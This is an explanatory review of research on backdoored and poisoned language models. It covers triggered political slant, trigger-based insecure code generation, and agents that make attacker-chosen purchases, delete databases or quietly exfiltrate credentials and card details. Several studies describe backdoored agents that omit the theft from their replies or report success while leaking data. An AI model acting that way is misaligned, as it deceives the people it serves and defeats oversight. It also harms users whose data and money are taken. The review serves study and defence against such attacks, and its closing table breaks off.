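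Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary persuasion experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because those experiments assign people to conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users in real life.

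The covert chatbot worked much like a model with a semantic trigger, since it acted only when an ordinary user raised the subject. The effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The estimate is also uncertain. If the groups were of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the error, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero or a few points.

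In the right conditions, current models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader on British political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

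| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and all of them had done paid research on the issues beforehand. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times as much as talking to professional fundraisers did.

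The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

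This is a problem for anyone who wants to hide the slant. An answer with dozens of one-sided claims persuades more, but it also looks like an argument, and a user who only wanted a summary would probably notice. A subtle slant loses much of the AI's persuasive effect. It could still do harm, because the slower AI with fewer claims moved opinion as much as the best human group did.

A slanted summary also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive (2.9 and 3.6 points) than a single message written by the same model, which implies that the single message moved opinion by about 7 points. That message openly argued for a position, so a covert slant would presumably move opinion less.

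A different experiment suggests people do absorb bias from a tool they are using for something else. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* (2026) describes research in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views moved towards the AI's position, whether it leaned left or right. Warning them about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference. The participants had to write about the issue, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the slant.

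Warnings can work, depending on their content. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 political issues tested, by at least 2 points each, while a plain label had little effect. The warnings described by UNN mentioned bias, not an intention to persuade, which might explain the different result. But users of a compromised model would get no warning of either kind, because the company running it wouldn't know it needed one.

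### What scale and repetition might change

A small average effect can matter if one model reaches enough people. Suppose 10 million voters use the same compromised assistant, and half of them oppose the attacker's position. If the slant moves those 5 million by 1 percentage point, as in the eight-week experiment, about 50,000 people change their answer. That could decide a very close vote, but most votes aren't that close, and people who change a survey answer don't necessarily vote differently.

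The example also assumes that these voters discuss the subject with the assistant as often as the experiment's participants did, which could easily be wrong. Many people might never ask about a particular policy, while questions about candidates may become common just before an election. The attacker can choose a topic that users often raise as the trigger, but more users would then see the slant and more journalists might test for it.

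Repetition could help the attacker by renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Someone who asks the same assistant about politics every week would keep receiving new arguments before the effect of the old ones wore off.

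But the covert chatbot had very little effect even after eight weeks of repetition. A few years of exposure might do more, or people might get used to the assistant's opinions and ignore them. Nobody has run an experiment that long. The effect could also be larger for an unfamiliar candidate or product than for an economic policy on which people already have a view, although people would probably ask fewer questions about the candidate or product in total.

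On present evidence, a slanted backdoor looks like a weak way to change many people's minds about a well-known political issue. There is more reason to worry about decisions that depend on a single answer, such as which printer to buy or whether to trust a small company. A buyer may ask only once and act on the reply straight away, so the effect doesn't need to last.

### Unplanned political bias

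Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, measured a kind of accidental slant that they call covert political bias. The model gives no political opinion, but it treats comparable subjects from opposite sides differently. It might add warnings only to one side's arguments, or require more evidence from that side. The order of facts can also create slant. A speech sounds worse when the model writes that it "was received well" but contained controversial claims than when the same facts appear in the reverse order.

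They used pairs of similar requests, such as one to criticise socialism and one to criticise capitalism. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of its harms. When asked the same about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Either answer might seem reasonable to someone who had not seen the other.

Another model rated each pair for differences in tone and framing on a three-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a percentage, where 100% meant full consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest of the commercial models, at 47.4%. The exact percentages depend on how strict the judge is, though Phan and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models in the same order. Some of the differences may be justified, because no two religions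 or presidents are exactly alike.

These biases presumably come from the training data and from choices made in post-training, not from a plan to deceive. They make a backdoor harder to notice because a slanted answer about politics is not unusual. Suppose one chatbot in 1,000 has a backdoor like the one Yan and colleagues planted, which raised the rate of negative answers about abortion from 10% to 32%. A negative answer is then 3.2 times as likely from a backdoored model as from a clean one. But because backdoored models are so rare, one such answer raises the probability of a backdoor only from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

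The slant is much easier to detect across many answers than in one. In 50 answers about abortion, the clean model would give about 5 negative ones and the backdoored model about 16. A tester who treated 10 or more negative answers as a sign of a backdoor would be wrong only about 2% of the time with either model. The tester must know how often the clean model answers negatively, though, and most users have no clean copy to compare with.

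Testers can look for a name that triggers slanted output by swapping different names into the same texts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this with 40 company names and measured how much the model's outputs changed. The name that triggered the slant stood out clearly, and so did the name of a similar company. The tester has to guess which names to try, and each one requires another run through the whole set of texts. An attacker can shrink the change in outputs only by weakening the slant.

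Even a clear difference in how a model treats two names doesn't show that anyone planned it. The breadth of the slant may offer a clue. Yan and colleagues' backdoors had little effect on related topics, whereas Phan and colleagues found similar asymmetries across dozens of political subjects. A model that is harsh on one politician but fair to that politician's allies is therefore more suspicious than one that leans the same way on everything. This is weak evidence, because a model can pick up an odd opinion of one person by accident, and a developer could hide a deliberate slant by making it as broad as an ordinary bias.

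## Insecure code written on a trigger

A backdoored coding model can write a program that works but contains a security flaw for an attacker to exploit later. Unlike an agent that executes commands, the model doesn't run the program itself, so the flaw can do harm only once somebody runs it. It can do so even if nobody reads the code, whereas a slanted answer does harm only if it influences somebody.

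### From the request to the attack

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a web page where customers can look up their orders, and the request happens to contain a trigger. The model writes a working page, but it copies whatever the customer types straight into a database query. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets a stranger type database commands into the search box and read everybody's orders.

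Before an attacker can exploit the code, the developer has to accept it, and the company's reviewers and scanners have to miss the flaw. The company then has to release the page where the attacker can reach it, and the attacker has to find the flaw before somebody fixes it. An attacker who published the model would have to search for programs that contain the flaw.

The company can stop the attack at any stage. It can reject models from unknown sources, scan the code as the assistant writes it, have a second developer read it, or pay testers to attack the page before release. After release, it can repair the flaw before an attacker exploits it. This process may take days or months, whereas a harness can execute an agent's command within seconds. But if a pipeline releases code without human review, only the automatic checks remain.

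### Poisoned code completion

The first attacks of this kind targeted code completion, in which a model suggests how to continue a program as the developer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two early models to suggest an insecure option at chosen points where a developer has to make a security decision, such as which encryption mode to use. Directly fine-tuning a model raised its confidence in the insecure option from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases.

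An attacker could also target one project by linking the bad suggestion to text that appears mainly in that project's files. In one such attack, the probability that an insecure encryption mode was the model's top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in the targeted project, and the model almost never put it first elsewhere. These figures don't measure how often programmers accepted the suggestion.

In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) attacked models that suggest longer pieces of code. They compared the earlier method with two of their own, which were harder to detect in the training data. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning set and counted how many relevant prompts led to at least one insecure completion.

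| Method | At least one in 10 completions | At least one in 50 completions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| First new method | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

A developer usually sees only a few suggestions, so these figures overstate the chance of seeing the flaw. If every completion had the same independent chance of being insecure, TrojanPuzzle's 20.4% would imply about 2.3% per completion. Fifty completions would then have given 68% instead of the observed 38.5%, so some prompts must have been much more susceptible than others. The average per completion is therefore between 2.3% and 20.4%.

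Yan and colleagues also tested virtual prompt injection on code, using a harmless extra line instead of a real flaw. After they poisoned 1% of Alpaca's fine-tuning data, the model added the line to 39.6% of its answers to 164 Python problems, but to only 3.0% of its answers to Java problems. The unpoisoned model never added the line unprompted, and added it only 6.1% of the time when explicitly told to. The attack was weaker on a larger model, perhaps because larger models are better at ignoring an irrelevant line during training. A real flaw might be easier to learn, since it would be part of the solution.

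### Flaws triggered by formatting

The strongest recent study is *Poison with Style* by Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026). They mainly targeted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which topped a leaderboard of open-weight coding models in May 2025. They trained it to write a chosen kind of flaw when the code in the prompt followed a particular formatting style. Formatting, such as line breaks and indentation, usually doesn't affect what a program does. Many developers use tools that format code automatically, so a victim's own formatting tool can add the trigger.

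To test the attack, the researchers took real programs that handled relevant tasks, removed a function from each, and asked the model to rewrite it. They scanned each result with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of flaws. Each percentage below is the share of individual answers that contained the flaw.

| Planted flaw | Backdoored, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Original, trigger | Original, no trigger |
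|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Injection of system commands | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Injection of scripts into web pages | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

When the trigger was present, the rate of insecure code across 1,000 randomly chosen programs ranged from 1.0% for SQL injection to 83.2% for script injection. Instructions to avoid the flaw had almost no effect. A fixed phrase like the one in the Sleeper Agents study was generally a weaker trigger than formatting, probably because formatting runs through the whole file.

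The attack reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy on one coding benchmark fell from 85.4% to between 73.8% and 82.9%, depending on the flaw, and on another from 90.5% to between 80.7% and 84.4%. A careful buyer who compared the model with the original would notice the loss, though Tran and colleagues consider it small. The attacker must also control the whole fine-tuning process, which used 13,638 to 32,706 training examples per flaw, about half of them poisoned. The attack therefore shows what someone who publishes a model can do, but not what someone could do by adding a few files to another developer's data.

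### The DeepSeek-R1 tests

The best-known case outside an attack experiment involves DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike describes giving the model 50 coding tasks under 121 variations of its standing instructions, such as saying that the code was for a company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task five times per variation. Another language model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

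DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when they contained no such details, a relative increase of about 43%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

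CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Worse code could then be a side effect, similar to emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike presents this as a possible explanation and did not test it. A policy brief from FDD (2025), an American think tank, linked the findings to a growing threat of adversarial influence and espionage from Chinese open-source models.

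The statistical evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. Each variation produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the 8.2-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing for a single comparison. But with 120 comparisons, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The significant results did include several politically sensitive groups, which gives the finding some support because chance alone would not make those groups more likely to appear.

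An attempt to replicate the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong user gersonkroiz reports testing two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference. That test could easily have missed a real effect. With 100 answers per condition, an 8-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the grader marked 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A second test on 282 tasks, graded by a scanner instead of a language model, also found no difference and is stronger evidence against the effect. gersonkroiz cautions that the original report left out many details and that the replicators had no background in security. The effect may still be real, but a better replication is needed to check it.

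Even a confirmed effect would not show that anyone planted a backdoor, because a model's flaw rate can vary with prompt style without one. In the formatting study, the original Qwen model, before the researchers altered it, was tested on a set of synthetic programs. It wrote code with the file-access flaw 29.3% of the time for unformatted prompts and 15.7% for prompts in the trigger style. That 13.6-point gap is larger than DeepSeek-R1's.

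Nearby code can have an even larger effect. In one task from the code security benchmark *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to complete a program that reads images. With four different selections of surrounding code, the result passed every test, but in every run an attacker could exploit it with a malformed image. A fifth selection happened to include a similar function with a safety check, and the model copied the check and wrote secure code every time. Someone who saw only the outputs might have suspected a hidden trigger.

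Other details fit a side effect better than sabotage. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* describes earlier CrowdStrike tests in which code for a professed Islamic State project had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Perhaps the model does worse work for any group it has learned to treat as bad. A saboteur would also have little reason to combine subtle flaws with frequent refusals, which draw attention to the subjects that trigger the behaviour. The flaws could still be intentional, since an attacker might prefer a weak effect that is harder to detect.

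### Attributing a flaw to a backdoor

Security flaws in a program are poor evidence of a backdoor because ordinary models write many of them. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, gave several models tasks that tend to produce common flaws. Scanners flagged 11.6% to 16.1% of the programs from the five models that reliably produced code. Naming an industry in the request, such as healthcare or nuclear power, made no significant difference overall. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between a user's stated identity and security flaws in code from two other models.

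These rates depend heavily on the tasks and the grader, as DeepSeek-R1's baselines of 19% and 85% show. The useful measure is therefore the difference between triggered and untriggered rates in the same test. If p₁ is the rate of flawed code with the trigger and p₀ the rate without it, the share of triggered flaws that the trigger accounts for is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a backdoored assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 contain the trigger. It writes flawed code for 12% of ordinary requests and 60% of triggered ones. The triggered requests produce 60 flawed programs. About 12 of those would have been flawed anyway, so the backdoor caused about 48, or 80%. The other 9,900 requests produce 1,188 flawed programs, bringing the total to 1,248. An investigator who picked a flawed program at random would have less than a 4% chance of finding one that the backdoor caused.

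The same formula gives 8.2/27.2 ≈ 30% for DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibet prompt. So even if the effect is real, about 70% of the flaws in code written with that prompt would have appeared without any mention of Tibet.

A tester who suspects the right trigger can compare the rates of insecure code with and without it. About 20 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a jump from 12% to 60%. For an increase from 19% to 27.2%, the tester would need about 400 of each for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the original model is available, the tester should also run it on the same prompts.

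Instructions in the surrounding code can also cause a model to write insecure code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found that such instructions made ten open-weight models write code with flaws of medium or higher severity 77% to 92% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% normally. This is prompt injection, and an investigator who has kept the full prompt can find the instruction. A backdoor leaves less evidence. Companies can usually trace each line of their own code to the person who added it, but Schuster and colleagues point out that they rarely keep a similar record of changes to a model's weights.

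### Scanners, tests and review

Flaws planted in code should be easier to catch than slanted prose because people largely agree on what counts as a flaw. A tester can show that a program lets strangers read its database, but can't prove in the same way that a summary of a politician's career is too harsh. Companies can also scan every program for flaws automatically.

In experiments on virtual prompt injection, the two defences that Yan and colleagues tried against slanted answers worked better overall against the code attack. Filtering the training data stopped the attack, and asking for an accurate and unbiased response reduced it somewhat. However, the planted line of code was irrelevant to the task, so it was much easier to spot than a real security hole.

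In the formatting study, CodeQL found every flaw that counted as a success, so a developer who ran the same scanner on the finished program would have been warned each time. But an attacker can choose flaws that scanners miss. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which disguised flaws got past several scanners, detectors based on language models, and human inspection.

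Scanners also miss flaws that nobody has disguised. Two scanners found nothing in 90 programs from six categories, but Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran examined the programs and judged 24 of them vulnerable. Of the 15 programs where a flaw could let an attacker inject scripts into a web page, 14 had it.

Ordinary tests are less useful than scanners for finding planted flaws. A tester can expose such a flaw only with hostile input, like the malformed image that GPT-5.4's code failed to handle.

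Human review depends on how carefully people look. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that developers check suggestions very little, and cite an experiment in which people with a coding assistant wrote code with more security flaws than people without one. Even the two reviewers who were looking for flaws in the 90 programs initially disagreed on 15 of them. But they had specific questions to settle, such as whether the program made user input safe before displaying it, and they agreed on every case after discussion.

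A defender can also examine the model instead of each program it writes. Yan, Arora and colleagues built a scanner that collects many of the model's completions of ordinary code and looks for a vulnerable pattern that keeps recurring, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. It was over 97% accurate on 117 models. But the defender has to choose in advance which kinds of flaw to look for, so an attacker could escape detection by using an unusual one.

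## Agents that take harmful actions through their tools

A backdoored agent can buy the wrong product, delete files or send private data to a stranger while doing the job its user asked for. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *BadAgent* that the text such an agent writes may not look harmful. An order for a pair of shoes, for example, looks like ordinary text, but it can do harm once a shop acts on it and charges the user's card.

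### How a backdoor travels through the loop

Many agents write a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, before each action, and the harness adds the thought, the action and its result to the context. A trigger that enters at one step can therefore affect every later step, unless the harness trims the context. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types of attack on this loop.

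In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. For example, when someone asks a shopping agent for sneakers, the agent searches only for Adidas ones. An agent can also behave normally for a few steps first. An agent asked to delete one file might find the right folder and then delete everything in it.

In an observation attack, the trigger is in a tool's output. For example, a backdoored shopping agent correctly searches for all kinds of sneakers, but buys an Adidas pair if the results include one, without considering whether another pair would suit the user better. Anyone who controls a web page or a product listing can supply this kind of trigger without contacting the user.

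A thought attack changes only the steps an agent takes, and the final answer stays correct. For example, an agent asked for a translation always sends the text to one particular translation service. The user gets a good translation and has no reason to complain, but the service's owner can read everything sent to it. If the text is a contract or a medical letter, that exposure could do more harm than a bad translation.

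An attack can combine these types, because "query" and "observation" refer to where the trigger is, while "thought" refers to what the payload changes. In the translation example, the trigger is also in the user's query.

Yang and colleagues tested the query and observation attacks by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on six kinds of agent task, including online shopping. They added up to 50 poisoned shopping examples to the training data. The attack success rate below is how often the agent showed the planted behaviour across 100 test requests for sneakers.

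| Poisoned examples | Share of all training examples | Share of shopping examples | Success of query attack | Success of observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The agent learned to react to a trigger in the user's words more easily than to one in the search results. In both cases, the harm was a worse purchase. With 50 poisoned examples, the agents still completed about 90% of the tasks, slightly more than the clean agent. But the benchmark's score for how well they did the task fell from 65 to 48 in the query tests and from 64 to 40 in the observation tests, partly because the available Adidas shoes sometimes had the wrong colour or size.

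For the thought attack, Yang and colleagues used about 4,000 training examples, of which 80 involved translation. The agent chose the attacker's preferred translation service more often as more of those 80 examples used it, while its ability to complete tasks hardly changed. Even if all 80 used it, they would be only about 2% of the data, and they would be hard to spot because each one shows a real tool producing a proper translation.

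### BadAgent and the two ways of counting poison

*BadAgent* was one of the first demonstrations that a backdoor could make an agent take harmful actions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters to operate a computer, browse the web and shop online. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a malicious program in the computer tasks, click a hidden button when browsing, and buy a product of the attacker's choice when shopping. The attacker typed the trigger into the request for the computer tasks, while the web page or the shop contained it for the other two.

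The attack success rate was at least 85% for every combination of model, task and fine-tuning method, and the payload never appeared in tests without the trigger. Those tests were small, however, each using a tenth of the task's data, or about 35 examples for shopping. A backdoor that produced its payload 8% of the time without the trigger would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 35 tests.

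In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues stress that their attack needed at most 500 poisoned examples, but in the main experiments those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data for the task. Producing 500 examples takes little work. To supply half of somebody else's dataset, however, an outsider would have to be its main contributor, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it can use any mixture they like. *BadAgent* assumes the attacker is such a publisher, so the low number is weak evidence that an outsider could do the same.

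Wang and colleagues also tried smaller shares of poisoned training data. Cutting the share to a fifth of its highest level lowered the success rate on computer tasks from 85% to 35% with one fine-tuning method, but left it at 100% with another. The paper labels the highest share 100%, but the same results appear in its main experiments, where the stated share is 50%, so its "20%" could mean a tenth of the training data.

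A later experiment separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to steal passwords when triggered, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently over 161 training runs. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did.

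Whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the share of poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models produced the payload on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit when poisoned examples were the majority. The clean examples seem to teach the agent when not to produce the payload, much as contrasting data tied an unusual trait to its trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

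The threshold of 750 poisoned examples may not apply to other attacks. Yang and colleagues needed only 40 for a query attack that made a shopping agent prefer one brand every time. Preferring a brand is close to what a shopping agent does anyway, so it may be easier to learn than adding an unrelated upload to a programming task.

### Which parts of the workflow are most exposed

Agents often store notes from earlier sessions, or search a collection of documents and add what they find to the context. A trigger can also reach the model through these notes and documents. For example, an agent might save part of a web page in March and retrieve that text in June, when the page no longer exists.

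Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, compared attacks on three stages of an agent's work: planning, retrieving information from memory, and using tools. They ran seven published attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, browsed the web or made driving decisions. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
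| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory was the most vulnerable stage for every model family except DeepSeek, though the margin for Qwen was only one percentage point. Feng and colleagues suggest that memory attacks work well because the agent keeps retrieving the poisoned text, which renews its effect. One planning attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against all five open-weight models when they made driving decisions, but less than 25% of the time when they answered questions or wrote code. In driving, each bad decision changes the situation the agent faces next, so small errors can build up.

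In the coding tests, the attacker tried to make the agent delete a database. In the worst case for Qwen2.5 72B, a memory attack succeeded 88% of the time. The agent's accuracy on its assigned task fell only from its normal 78% to 76%, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen almost no change.

Feng and colleagues' summary describes the GPT figures in the table as rates of "trigger persistence", but their results section presents the same three numbers as average attack success rates. The figures therefore measure how often the attacker got the intended result, not how many steps the effect lasted. The effect must have lasted long enough to change what the agent did, but the figures don't distinguish an attack that worked immediately from one that worked ten steps later.

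Most of these attacks also change what the model reads, not its weights. The researchers probably could not have edited the weights of Claude or Gemini. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, separates backdoors in weights from those in memory because the first kind requires replacing the model, the second requires clearing the memory, and neither repair fixes the other problem. Matsuoka also cites *AgentPoison*, a memory attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned.

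*BadAgent*, the only attack in the comparison that originally relied on retraining, succeeded 7% to 27% of the time, far below the 85% that Wang and colleagues reported. The framework applies every attack as a change to one component of the workflow, so it may not have reproduced the retraining. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how harmful text spreads through an agent than of how well a backdoor in the weights would work.

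### Stealing data with a tool call

An agent that steals data needs more than a backdoor. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

A backdoored agent can steal a secret only if it can reach the secret (S), the trigger appears (T), the agent has the authority to act (A), the data has a way out (E), and the attacker can receive and decode the data (R).

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to do only ordinary programming tasks until the date in the context reached a chosen year. From then on, the agent made the tool call the user needed and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually making both calls in the same step.

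None of the agent's replies mentioned the upload in the main tests. When the researchers gave the unmodified model the same tool call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored agent had therefore learned to leave out the upload from training examples whose replies described only the legitimate work. Its basic training did not reward the omission.

A date trigger affects every user at the same moment. Before the chosen year, only false triggers could expose the backdoor. Their rate was between 0% and 0.6%. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent that handled 10,000 requests before that year would upload credentials about 30 times. Once the year begins, nearly every request leads to an upload, which gives the victim more chances to notice, though a single upload is enough to steal a password.

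Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used ordinary words related to a subject as the trigger, so that the backdoor would activate for people who ask about that subject. They imagined an attacker who publishes a model as a specialist assistant for people who stream video, care for someone with Alzheimer's disease or study AI. When a question contains the right combination of words, the agent looks up stored information about the user, such as a name and location, and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a search.

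In tests on three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 94% to 99% of triggered questions, and the false-trigger rate was 0.3% or lower when the trigger contained at least two words. The false-trigger rate was measured on 5,000 general questions, few of which were probably about streaming or dementia, so it might be higher for a carer whose question contains only one of the trigger words.

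The attacker's server can also send a reply, which the agent treats as a search result. The reply can combine useful information with hints that lead the agent to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimated that an attacker could collect nearly 8 of 10 chosen details over five turns if the user always cooperated, but fewer than one if the conversation had a 25% chance of continuing usefully at each turn. They calculated these figures from the success rates of the separate steps and did not observe them in conversations. The experiments used invented profiles in a closed test environment, so they satisfied Matsuoka's conditions by design. In practice, the theft would depend on the agent having access to both the stored profile and an unrestricted internet connection.

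### Long conversations as a trigger

Wen and colleagues used the length of the input to trigger two kinds of disclosure. In one experiment, the model was supposed to repeat its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It learned this limit approximately, repeating the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The prompts in these tests were not in its training data. The model could also repeat prompts made of random characters, though less reliably, which shows that it was copying the current prompt rather than recalling an earlier one.

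In the other experiment, the payload was a tool call that emailed the conversation to the attacker once it was long enough.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Tool call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The 75% is 24 of only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the real conversation, so a success doesn't mean that the agent copied the whole conversation. They also didn't assume that the harness would send the email. In Matsuoka's terms, the experiment showed that the trigger could appear and that the model could attempt the theft, but not that the data would leave or reach anyone. Wen and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say its practical effect depends on the model, the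 tools and the rules for executing calls.

A length trigger adds to the harm because it activates in long conversations, where users have probably shared more information that could be stolen. The thresholds in these experiments were too low to single out such conversations, though. Seven hundred tokens is about a page of text, and many agents have more than that in their context before the user types anything. An attacker would need a much higher threshold to target long conversations, and these experiments don't show how accurately a model could learn one.

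### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can get similar behaviour by changing a model's chat template instead of its weights. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, for example by marking which text came from the user. Publishers often bundle it with the weights in a single file, and it runs each time somebody uses the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that someone who republishes a popular model can add a condition to its template.

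Write T(m) for the text that the original template makes from a conversation m. The altered template T′ checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, puts a hidden instruction h at the start:

T′(m) = h ⊕ T(m) if the message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The model then obeys h as though the operator had written it. Strictly speaking, the backdoor is in the downloaded file rather than the model, so this is a variant of the attacks described so far. It resembles a prompt injection that comes with the product. The attacker needs no training data or heavy computation, only a way to get people to download the file.

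Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent an altered copy of Qwen3 14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was wording that appears on ordinary checkout pages. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the attacker's server, then filled in the form, completed the purchase and reported success. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. There were few trials, but this attack is more harmful than the biased shopping of 2024 because it steals the buyer's card details while still buying exactly what they ordered.

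In the other demonstration, an everyday instruction from a developer made a coding agent insert a link to the attacker's script into the web application it was building. The agent also did the requested work, and its explanation didn't mention the link. When somebody opened the finished application, the script stole login data from their browser. The attack therefore put visitors at risk even if they had never used the agent.

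Fogel and colleagues also ran two agent benchmarks with three models.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | Lowest of the three |

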